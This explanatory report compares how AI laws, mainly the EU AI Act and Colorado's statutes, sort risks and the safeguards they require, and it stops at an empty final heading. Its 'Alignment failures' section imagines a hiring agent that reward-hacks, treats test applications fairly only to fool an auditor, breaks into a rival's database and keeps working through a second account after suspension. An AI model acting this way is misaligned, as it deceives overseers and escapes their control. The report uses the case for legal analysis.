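# How risk categories in AI laws shape the safeguards those laws require

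## Risk categories, safeguards and alignment failures in AI law

A risk taxonomy in AI law is the set of categories a statute uses to sort AI systems, models or harms and decide which duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sorts mostly by use, so software that screens job applicants carries heavier duties than a spam filter. Colorado's laws apply to decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. Laws in California, New York and Illinois address mass casualties and very costly damage. They apply to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. All these laws require safeguards, which here means tests, audits, notices, human review and incident reports.

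*Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) collects the reasons scholars have given against leaving AI to the courts. Injured people often cannot see how the system works, trace the injury to one company, or pay for an expert who might be able to. Rules that apply before anyone is hurt avoid some of these problems, and lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic have turned to them. But lawmakers must then specify what the rules are meant to prevent, and that choice shapes the safeguards the law requires.

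### The four jobs of a risk category

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) argues that the risks a risk-based rule has to reduce determine its scope, so lawmakers should settle why they need a definition of AI before they argue about what AI is. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) uses a list by the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin of five decisions that any risk-based regulator makes, knowingly or not: who or what is at risk, how much risk is tolerable, how to assess it, how to categorise it, and how to tie the categories to institutions and resources. Statutes are easier to compare by what their risk categories do in the text. The categories determine whom the law covers, what they must assess, what triggers a duty, and what they must report.

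European meat inspection, one of Fry's examples, has all four. The risk is to public health, measured by the presence of bacteria such as salmonella. The rules cover farmers and abattoirs. A sign of risk in an animal or carcass triggers a further examination, and farmers and abattoirs must pass information about food risks to one another.

The safeguards in AI laws don't always fit the risk categories they apply to. The EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, but its definition of a "serious incident", which determines what a company must report, is about AI systems (the finished products). That definition fits the underlying models badly. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes how the European Commission has tried to fix the mismatch with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches of a model. Because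 the guidelines are not binding, the Act can cover a model that then fails in a way nobody clearly has to report.

Lawmakers also disagree about what AI laws should cover. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulation target uses and impact and rely on technical proxies only sparingly. The frontier laws rely on such a proxy, the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to check but does not indicate what the model is for.

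AI regulation mostly omits one of Black and Baldwin's decisions, how much risk to tolerate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) compared the EU AI Act, China's sectoral rules and the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and found that none of them sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk or provides a method for checking whether a system meets it. In aviation, by contrast, a flight-control function may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion per operating hour, and engineers certify software against the requirements that follow from that figure. Without a comparable limit and method, a company that must assess risk decides for itself how much is acceptable.

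### The five parts of a definition

A statutory definition of risk has up to five parts: the kind of harm, how AI causes it, how severe it must be, which systems or companies are covered, and when the law begins to apply. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes enough of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, to show most of these parts. The harm is injury or financial damage, and the severity threshold is more than 50 people or $1 billion. One way AI can cause the harm is by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", a phrase that also indicates that the law covers frontier developers.

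Kaminski explains that the law normally treats a harm as something that has already happened and a risk as something that may happen; the US Supreme Court has held that the mere risk of a future injury does not give a person standing to sue. A statute may count dangers found in testing or only injuries that have occurred, so the same threshold of 50 casualties can have very different effects.

In a hypothetical case, a staffing agency builds a hiring agent on a frontier model that it licenses from the developer. The agent reads applications, ranks the applicants and sends interview invitations. After some months, it turns out to rank people over 50 well below younger applicants with the same record.

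An AI agent's biased ranking of job applicants is the central case for a discrimination law. The harm is unequal treatment on a protected ground in a decision about somebody's job, and one rejected applicant may be enough for the law to apply. The law covers the staffing agency because it uses the system, and may also cover whoever built it. A law that sorts systems by use applies sooner and more crudely. Nobody has to show that the ranking is biased, because the legislature has already listed recruitment as a risky use, and the main duties apply before the agent is put to work. Under a catastrophe law the bias does not count, because rejected applicants, however many, are not mass casualties. The staffing agency has no duties under that law because it did not train the model. The developer does, but those duties concern what somebody building a weapon might do with the model.

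Suppose the agent, under pressure to fill vacancies faster, breaks into a rival's database for candidates' phone numbers. The discrimination law offers little basis for acting on this. The use-based law may cover the break-in, depending on how it defines an incident. The catastrophe law may well list unrequested intrusions by a model as a cause of harm, but the theft of phone numbers is far less severe than the harm it requires. Such an event is a near miss because it shows a danger but causes no harm that the law counts.

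### The safeguards

Kaminski sorts the tools of risk regulation into three groups: precautionary measures such as bans and licences, the assessment and reduction of risk, and measures for products already on the market, such as monitoring and recalls. In her reading, AI laws rely heavily on assessment and make little use of the other tools.

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The developer usually runs it before release, sometimes with outside testers, and sees the results first. Anyone else sees them only if the law or the company provides for it. Results depend on whether the developer has added its protections yet, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that companies disclose tests from both before and after. Comparing the two shows how much the protections reduce the danger. Small changes to the form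 of a prompt can also alter the results. Levy and Perl cite work in which such changes switched leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent.

In an *impact assessment* (or risk assessment), a company writes down the risks of a system and what it will do about them. Kaminski traces different versions to different areas of law and practice. One comes from American environmental law, where an agency must publish its assessment before a project starts so that the public can object. Another comes from licensing, and a regulator holds the company to it. A third comes from corporate risk management, runs continuously, and may never be shared outside the company. The EU's *conformity assessment*, in which the provider of a high-risk system establishes before sale that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, is a form of licensing, although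 providers often do the checking themselves and Kaminski called the version in the 2021 draft "ultra-lite".

A *frontier AI framework* is a document that a developer writes in advance and publishes to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on these documents across the state frontier AI bills, even as the federal government opposes state regulation.

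In a *third-party audit*, an outside body checks whether a developer or system meets the law or the developer's own commitments. Illinois requires one every year (Edinger 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). An audit can check whether a firm has followed its risk framework, or whether the framework itself is adequate. Australian financial regulation, as Fry describes it, requires an independent review of the first question every year and of the second every three years. A company could pass the first check for years with a framework that would fail the second. Audits also differ in who receives the findings, and an audit that only the company reads is much weaker than one that goes to a regulator.

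*Notice* and *human review* are the safeguards that reach the person affected. Notice means that the company using a system tells people that AI is used in a decision about them, or explains the decision afterwards. Human review means that a member of staff checks the decision, either before it takes effect or when the person appeals. Most of the instruments that Kaminski compared gave people no right to contest a decision.

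The developer of an AI system, or the company using it, sends an *incident report* to an authority after something has gone wrong. The authority may or may not publish the report. The reporting threshold is the harm or evidence that must exist before the duty to report applies. If the threshold is a sign of danger rather than an injury, the report can serve as a warning and help prevent harm.

### Alignment failures

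An alignment failure occurs when a model pursues something its developer or user did not intend, or undermines their oversight. The hypothetical hiring agent can illustrate three kinds of alignment failure.

Suppose the staffing agency trains the agent to raise the share of invitations that applicants accept. The agent learns to invite people who would say yes to any interview, qualified or not. This is *reward hacking*, scoring well on the measure without doing the job. Then an auditor tests for age bias with made-up applications, and the agent recognises them and ranks only those fairly, which is *deceiving overseers*. When the agency suspends the agent for repairs, it keeps working through a second account it had opened for itself, which is *evading control*. If such evasions left people unable to reliably direct, correct or stop the system, that would be *loss of control*.

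These behaviors can be alignment failures even if they injure no one, because the test is what people intended and whether they can still oversee the model. Legal definitions of risk start from a harm, so a case can fall under one classification and not the other. An agent that deceives its auditor about something trivial is a serious alignment failure, but it may have caused no harm that a statute covers. The biased ranking is a harm, but it might come from a model that did exactly what its developer asked, using biased records.

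Deception also weakens the safeguards themselves. Levy and Perl propose certifying AI systems by estimating how often they fail under random disturbance. Like the aviation engineers they borrow from, they treat failures as chance events and leave out deliberate attacks. But a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test does not fail by chance, so its certificate would be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

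### Two accounts of where safeguards come from

Kaminski argues that lawmakers who call a harm a risk have already partly chosen the remedy. People who think in terms of risk try to predict harm across populations, multiplying its probability by the size of the loss. They also assume that some risks are worth taking for the benefits. Lawmakers who adopt this approach take on what she calls "policy baggage", the tools and problems of environmental, health and safety law. The usual tool is assessment followed by mitigation. One problem is that regulators assume the technology will be used and only needs fixing. Another is that experts end up deciding policy questions as if they were scientific ones. For example, regulators once used a factor of one hundred to convert the results of animal cancer studies to humans, which was a policy judgement. People whom the system fails to protect also often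 get no compensation.

This approach deals poorly with harms that are hard to measure. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of fairness metrics, several of which are just comparisons of error rates. A company can improve its score on such a metric without considering whether it may judge an applicant by other people's records in the first place. A Finnish tribunal objected to that practice in a case about automated credit decisions.

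Kaminski compared five instruments: the EU's data protection regulation, the draft AI Act, the NIST framework, a federal bill and a Washington state bill. Some form of impact assessment was central to all five, under five different names, and none set up a true licensing regime. This is decent evidence for the broad claim that framing regulation in terms of risk leads to impact assessments. It gives less support to the narrower claim that each kind of risk leads to its own safeguards, because the five defined risk quite differently but all relied on impact assessment. The Washington bill was mainly about bias, while the federal bill covered any material negative impact on consumers. The draft AI Act does lend the narrower claim some support, since it required outside bodies to assess systems that affected physical safety but let providers themselves assess most of those that affected rights.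 Kaminski explains such differences by the field of law each tool came from, which shapes how the tool works whatever it is called.

*Regulating AI* (2026) applied her framework to policy reports from US states and found the expected pattern. Committees reduced the problem of algorithmic bias to a requirement for model risk assessments, and the reports largely left out the option of slowing or refusing AI. But the study also found that industry had disproportionate influence on the committees' work, which suggests that the choice of tools may result from political bargaining and have little to do with how risk is defined.

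New York is the best example for the bargaining view. In June 2025 the legislature passed the RAISE Act. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that version would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks and required companies to report safety incidents. New York's governor can ask for amendments even after a bill has passed. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that the industry groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress were pressing for a veto, and that Chamber of Progress said the bill had no clear policy rationale. The governor rewrote the bill instead. The San Francisco Public Press reported that a 12-line change copied from California's weaker law replaced early warning with reporting after the fact, and that California's legislators had made the same change to their own bill weeks before passing it. The New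 York bill covered mass casualties and enormous damage both before and after the rewrite, so the kind of harm cannot explain the change.

The San Francisco paper is hostile to the rewrite. So is The American Prospect, which calls it a "gutting" but also prints the governor's defence of New York's AI laws as common sense. A lobbying campaign followed by a weaker bill is good but only circumstantial evidence that the lobbying weakened it. Kaminski also acknowledges the role of politics, writing that any version of risk regulation reflects the institutions and the parties in power when it was made. Her claim is better read as one about the options available to lawmakers, who then choose among them through political bargaining.

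The accounts diverge on cases where laws define risk the same way but require different safeguards, or define it differently but require the same ones. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes a possible example of the second kind. The proposed federal Great American AI Act is a product-safety measure meant to correct market failures, with federally licensed independent auditors, while the EU Act is based on rights. Yet the Center finds that American developments point in a similar direction to European ones. State laws that match in both definition and safeguard can mislead, because one legislature may have copied another's text. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Illinois modelled its law on California's and New York's. Copying carries over both the definition and the safeguard, so three matching laws are then closer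 to one piece of evidence than to three.

### Legal status in December 2026

Some of these instruments are not binding, and Congress may override some that are. A House draft from June would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft from September would also override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither has become law. Meanwhile, some states have kept legislating despite the president's warning (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, 2026), and three had frontier AI laws by October (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The effective date for SB 53 comes from *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of AI rules.

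| Instrument | Status |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) | In force; duties take effect in stages |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Enacted; the legislature returned to the subject in 2026 |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Enacted |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed; never became law |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 29, 2025; in effect since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, with the governor's amendments |
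| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026 |
| State legislative resolutions on AI risk | Statements of a legislature's position; no binding duties on companies |

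## The EU AI Act's tiers based on how a system is used

The EU AI Act sorts systems mainly by their intended purpose. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines this purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. The staffing agency with the hiring agent is both a provider and a deployer.

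In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The high-risk rules described here are law, but most do not bind companies yet.

### How the Act sorts a system

Article 5 bans a short list of practices. They include AI that manipulates people into significant harm or exploits their age or disability, social scoring, predicting crimes from profiling alone, and building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping. It also bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, biometric systems that infer traits such as race or political opinion, and live facial recognition by police in public places. Some of the bans have exceptions. For example, an employer may use AI to read its staff's moods only for medical or safety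 reasons.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page describes two routes into the high-risk category. The product route applies if, first, the AI is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and second, that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. For example, a system that stops a lift when something blocks the door is a safety component, while software that looks for tumours in X-rays can itself qualify as a medical device.

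The other route is Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as welfare and credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Recruitment is one of the listed uses, so the list covers the hiring agent.

A provider can still take a listed system out of the high-risk category if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must either perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A tool that only converts CVs to a uniform layout would probably qualify. The hiring agent would not, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and ranking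 applicants on their personal records is profiling.

Article 50 adds transparency duties. Chatbot providers must ensure that people are told they are talking to a machine, and deployers must label deepfakes. Providers of image, audio, video and text generators must mark the output as artificial, and those with products on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply. These duties cut across the tiers, since a recruitment chatbot can be high-risk and also have to disclose that it is a chatbot. Popular summaries nonetheless treat them as a separate "limited risk" tier between high-risk and unregulated. A system that falls under none of these rules has no mandatory requirements of its own, though the Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

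### Who judges the risk

The legislature made most of the classification decisions when it wrote Article 5 and Annex III. The Commission can add a use to Annex III if it is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* starts from the purpose the provider specifies. The provider also decides whether the exemption applies, without needing an authority's prior approval. It must document that decision before sale, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to a national authority on request.

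The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with examples by February 2, 2026, but it was still taking comments on a draft until June 23. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that the final version will not bind anyone unless the EU's Court of Justice affirms it.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) finds no method for calculating risk in sources ranging from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines, and shows that each part of the definition allows very different results.

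The probability of harm depends on whether it is measured for a single use or over many uses. Suppose a system has a one in 100,000 chance of harming somebody each time it is used. Over a million independent uses in a year, the expected number of harms is ten, and at least one is practically certain. Rare harms raise a different problem, because one school of statistics allows a provider that has never recorded a harm to estimate the probability as zero, which gives the provider a reason to collect little data.

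There is no common unit for measuring severity. Courts have awarded money for some violations of rights, as when the Commission had to pay €400 for unlawfully transferring a person's data. Nobody has a comparable figure for damage to democracy or free expression, and the Commission concluded in 2021 that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money. Gasiola and colleagues think severity can be ranked instead, since courts already decide which of two rights weighs more in a given case.

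The usual way to combine the two is expected risk, which multiplies the probability P(E) of each harmful event E by its severity s(E) and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Multiplying a harm's probability by its severity treats a one in a million chance of a harm of size 1,000,000 the same as a certain harm of size 1. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act instead puts severity before probability, and weighs the result against the system's purpose and the cost of regulating it. The ban on live facial recognition by police, for instance, does not depend on how likely the harm is. The lists in the Act fit this reading, but lawmakers could have written the same lists without calculating anything.

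Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider picks whichever interpretation gives it the lightest duties. The danger seems smaller for the Article 6 exemption than they suggest, because its four conditions describe tasks, and a system that profiles people cannot qualify whatever risk its provider calculates. A provider could more easily exploit the condition for "preparatory" tasks. It might, for example, describe a tool that summarises applications for a recruiter as preparatory, even if the summaries largely determine whom the recruiter calls. Calculations matter more once a system is high-risk, because its provider must then judge how much of the remaining risk is acceptable.

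### What the high-risk label requires

Articles 9 to 15 set the same requirements for exam-grading programs, border-control systems and AI in medical devices, though a system's intended purpose affects how its provider applies each requirement.

Article 9 requires a risk management system that covers the product's whole life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them and test the system. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the article doesn't define this with a number, a gap that Levy and Perl found in AI regulation generally.

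Under Article 10, training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The staffing agency would have to check whether its records include enough successful older employees and look for biases that could lead to discrimination.

Article 11 requires technical documentation that lets authorities assess whether the system complies. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, so that someone can later trace situations in which it posed a risk. Article 13 requires instructions for deployers that state the system's limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it may cause harm.

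Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against poisoned training data and inputs crafted to mislead the model. It also addresses feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own biased output.

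Deployers have fewer duties than providers. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell people when a listed system makes or assists a decision about them. Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from some deployers: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. These deployers must describe who could be harmed and how, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if harm occurs. They must then notify the authority of the results. An ordinary private staffing agency does not have to do this assessment, even if it uses AI to select candidates for interviews.

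Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and reviewing evidence of how the system performs after it is sold. The staffing agency would need help with much of this because it did not build the underlying model. Article 25 therefore requires a written agreement specifying the information and technical access that the model's supplier will give the agency. Separate rules on general-purpose models set out the model developer's own duties.

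### Who checks before sale

Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment. An outside check involves a *notified body*, an inspection organisation designated by a member state, but in most listed areas no notified body takes part. The European Commission's *Article 43* page describes the procedures. The Omnibus changed some details for products.

| System | Who checks |
|---|---|
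| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied official technical standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, in other cases | A notified body |
| The other seven areas of Annex III | The provider |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever checks under the product's own law, often a notified body |
| Products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and now machinery | Authorities and bodies under the sector's own law |

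When a biometric system meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside check, the public market surveillance authority does it instead of a notified body.

The staffing agency would thus assess its own hiring agent. It would examine its quality management and technical documentation, declare that the system complies, and apply the CE mark, which is also used on toys and kettles. The final Act keeps the division between safety and rights that Kaminski noticed in the 2021 draft. The Commission can require outside assessment in the other seven areas, but it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

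Even for products, an outside check is less certain than the wording of Article 6 suggests. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards. The European Union clarified in the Omnibus that manufacturers keep this option when they add high-risk AI, provided they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

### Serious incidents

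A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the report is normally due within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may submit an incomplete first report if time is short. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering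 the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures.

Reports normally go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, but they generally go to the Commission's AI Office if the same company or group built both the model and the system. The law firm Freshfields explains that a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it cannot reach the provider, which includes getting no answer within 24 hours. Companies in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act and report other incidents under their sector's rules, according to Latham & Watkins.

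The part about fundamental rights makes the definition cover much more than accidents. The hiring agent's bias against people over 50 could be reportable after a single unlawful rejection, because EU law bans age discrimination in employment. The theft of candidates' phone numbers from a rival's database may also qualify, as a breach of data protection law. But the definition still requires a result of this kind, so Article 73 does not require a report of a near miss, such as when the agent opens a second account for itself and the agency notices before anything else happens.

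The Omnibus postponed the parts of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set their requirements, but it did not change the date of Article 73, so the incident reporting duty has formally applied since August 2, 2026. That duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, but the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is hard to see who would have to report before then.

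### Duties from product-safety law

The AI Act took much of this system from the EU's older approach to product safety, in which legislation sets essential requirements in general terms and standards organisations write the technical details. If a manufacturer follows those standards, its product is presumed to comply. The manufacturer then documents its work, obtains an outside assessment where the law requires one, and applies the CE mark. The Act also adopted the older system's vocabulary of importers, distributors, withdrawals and recalls.

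This origin explains why the Act focuses on the moment of sale and largely exempts earlier research and testing, just as a toy law might exempt a prototype in a workshop. It also explains why late standards could delay the law, since "appropriate" accuracy means little to an engineer until someone specifies a test.

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, measured how much of the high-risk regime concerns AI. The researchers, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, used the Act's numbering and words such as "shall" to split Articles 8 to 15 into 111 candidate requirements. They removed permissions, duties on the Commission and other passages that impose nothing on companies, which left 87. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research then sorted these by whether they address a source of risk specific to AI, require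 a process, or require a document. Each rater gave a confidence score, and more confident votes counted for more.

| Article | Requirements | AI-specific risk | Process | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10, data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11, technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12, logging | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13, instructions | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14, human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
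| 15, accuracy, robustness and security | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |

Only 31 percent of the requirements directly concern an AI-specific risk. Article 9, the regime's central provision, contains none of these because it requires providers to identify the risks themselves. This fits Kaminski's view that a regulatory tool keeps the traits of the field of law it came from.

The raters also named the risk behind each requirement they had marked as AI-specific. Two researchers merged the raters' 107 labels into 40 risk sources. Seventeen concern problems with data, such as unrepresentative samples and mislabeled examples. Thirteen concern the people who use or supervise the system, and ten are technical, including data poisoning and weak robustness.

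Schnitzer and colleagues found that their list lacks three subjects that AI risk taxonomies usually include: explainability, distribution shift (when a system meets data unlike its training data) and emergent behaviour (behaviour that nobody designed). They left an entry-by-entry comparison with any taxonomy for later work. Two of the gaps are debatable, because the list includes output that people cannot interpret, which is close to explainability, and poor robustness could cover distribution shift. Emergent behaviour is the clearest omission, but the preamble to the Omnibus names "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address, and Article 9 requires providers to deal with any foreseeable risk, listed or not.

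The count also depends on judgement. The four raters all worked at the same institution, and their agreement was weakest for the AI-specific group, where it only just reached the usual threshold for "substantial" agreement. A lawyer might have classified some of the logging duties differently. Still, these issues are unlikely to change the count enough to turn 27 out of 87 into a majority.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

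The largest change was to the dates. Duties for the uses in Annex III move from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products move from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The official reason was that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the Commission had wanted the duties to start only after it confirmed that the standards were available. The Council and Parliament rejected this and fixed the dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

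The delay may be permanent for some systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly, and its provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2, 2030. A company that releases hiring software in November 2027 and does not change its design could avoid the high-risk rules indefinitely, although AI products that never change are rare.

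The Omnibus also narrowed the route by which AI in products counts as high-risk. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Omnibus moved machinery to the part of Annex I where few of the Act's provisions apply directly, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. For other products, the Commission can limit duties under the AI Act where a sector's own law protects people equally well.

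The European Union did not amend Annex III, so the uses that count as high-risk have not changed. Providers that use the exemption still have to register, but their public entry no longer has to include a short summary of their grounds. Authorities can still request the full assessment. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists other relief, such as simpler documentation for companies with fewer than 750 employees that meet certain financial limits.

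But the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, giving it sole authority over most systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. For the tiers based on use, the Omnibus mostly changed when the duties start and who enforces them. It changed the categories themselves mainly in product law and Article 5.

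Since December 2, 2026, an addition to Article 5 has put AI systems in the Act's prohibited category if they generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The preamble mentions data cleaning, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. For general-purpose generators, the ban therefore in effect requires safeguards, and it depends on what the system can do as well as on what the provider says it is for.

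## Colorado's laws on automated decisions about people

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), an AI law, also had a "high-risk" category. Its exemptions for narrow procedural tasks and for detecting decision patterns closely resemble those in the EU AI Act. But it was an anti-discrimination law, and most of its duties concerned discrimination. In May 2026, before it took effect, the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires companies to tell people when software influences a decision about them and to let them challenge the result.

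### What the 2024 law required

SB 24-205 defined *algorithmic discrimination* as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people because of their age, race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. A hiring tool that marks applicants down for being over 50 is an example of differential treatment. A tool that rewards a recent degree may have a differential impact on the same applicants, even if it doesn't use their age. Because the definition covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, which disparities counted depended on existing civil rights law.

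A *consequential decision* was one that materially affected whether somebody got education, a job, a financial service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on what terms. An AI system was *high-risk* if it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in it. A system was a substantial factor if its output helped with the decision and could change the outcome. The law sorted systems by use, much as the EU does, and required companies to look for discrimination.

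Developers and deployers both had to use *reasonable care* to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care, the standard in negligence law, is vague, so the statute presumed that a company had met it if the company carried out the law's more specific duties. The attorney general would have had to rebut that presumption.

Many of those specific duties make sense because discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A rejected applicant of 55 sees one rejection. The staffing agency with the hiring agent has the records of everybody the agent ranked, so it is in a much better position to notice that people over 50 keep landing near the bottom. The law therefore required deployers to:

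- run a risk-management programme, with named processes and staff, for finding and reducing risks of discrimination
- complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and within 90 days after a substantial modification became available
- check every year that the system was not causing discrimination

The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, inputs, outputs and known limitations, analyse whether it posed a risk of discrimination, and record what the company had done about that risk. A new assessment was required after a "substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. An update that made the system worse for all applicants equally would not have triggered one.

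Developers had to give deployers documentation on how they had tested the system for discrimination, how they had examined the training data for bias, and which risks remained. If a developer's own testing showed that a system in use had caused or probably caused discrimination, the developer had 90 days to disclose the risk to the attorney general and to every deployer it knew of. The same deadline applied if a developer received a credible report of discrimination from a deployer. Deployers had 90 days to notify the attorney general after discovering that their system had caused discrimination.

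A deployer had to report discrimination against even one person, but only if it discovered that the discrimination was *unlawful*. That requirement raised the threshold, because a company has good reasons not to write down such a legal conclusion.

The law did not require an outside audit. Deployers could do their own impact assessments or hire someone else to do them, and some deployers with fewer than 50 employees did not have to do one. The attorney general could demand an assessment, but the public could not get it through an open-records request.

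Some safeguards had little to do with discrimination. Deployers had to notify people before the decision, give the principal reasons for an adverse one, let them correct wrong personal data, and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. These requirements protect anyone a company judges on bad information. For example, a lender might reject an applicant of any race because of a wrong income figure.

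### The lawsuit and the repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. Legislators began by postponing the law in an August 2025 special session, which moved its start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to a February 2026 update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (Werner, 2024).

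On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) describes the case as a conflict between AI developers' free speech rights and the state's rules on algorithmic discrimination. The federal government moved to join the suit on April 24, its first intervention in a case against state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

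The Justice Department (2026) objected to Colorado's law under the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional rule against unequal treatment by states. It argued that the law required companies to prevent unintentional differences in impact between groups, and that it exempted discrimination meant to advance diversity.

The statute's text only partly supports each argument. It covered unintentional impact, but only where that impact was already unlawful. The diversity exemption applied to systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants. It would have covered a tool that searched for more women to invite to apply, but probably not one that ranked women higher once they had applied. Still, a company that chooses whom to invite by sex is treating people differently, so the objection had some basis.

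No court had settled these questions when the legislature acted. A federal court issued a temporary restraining order against enforcement on April 27 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the old law that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Polis signed the replacement on May 14. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's pending case could delay it.

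### What the 2026 law covers

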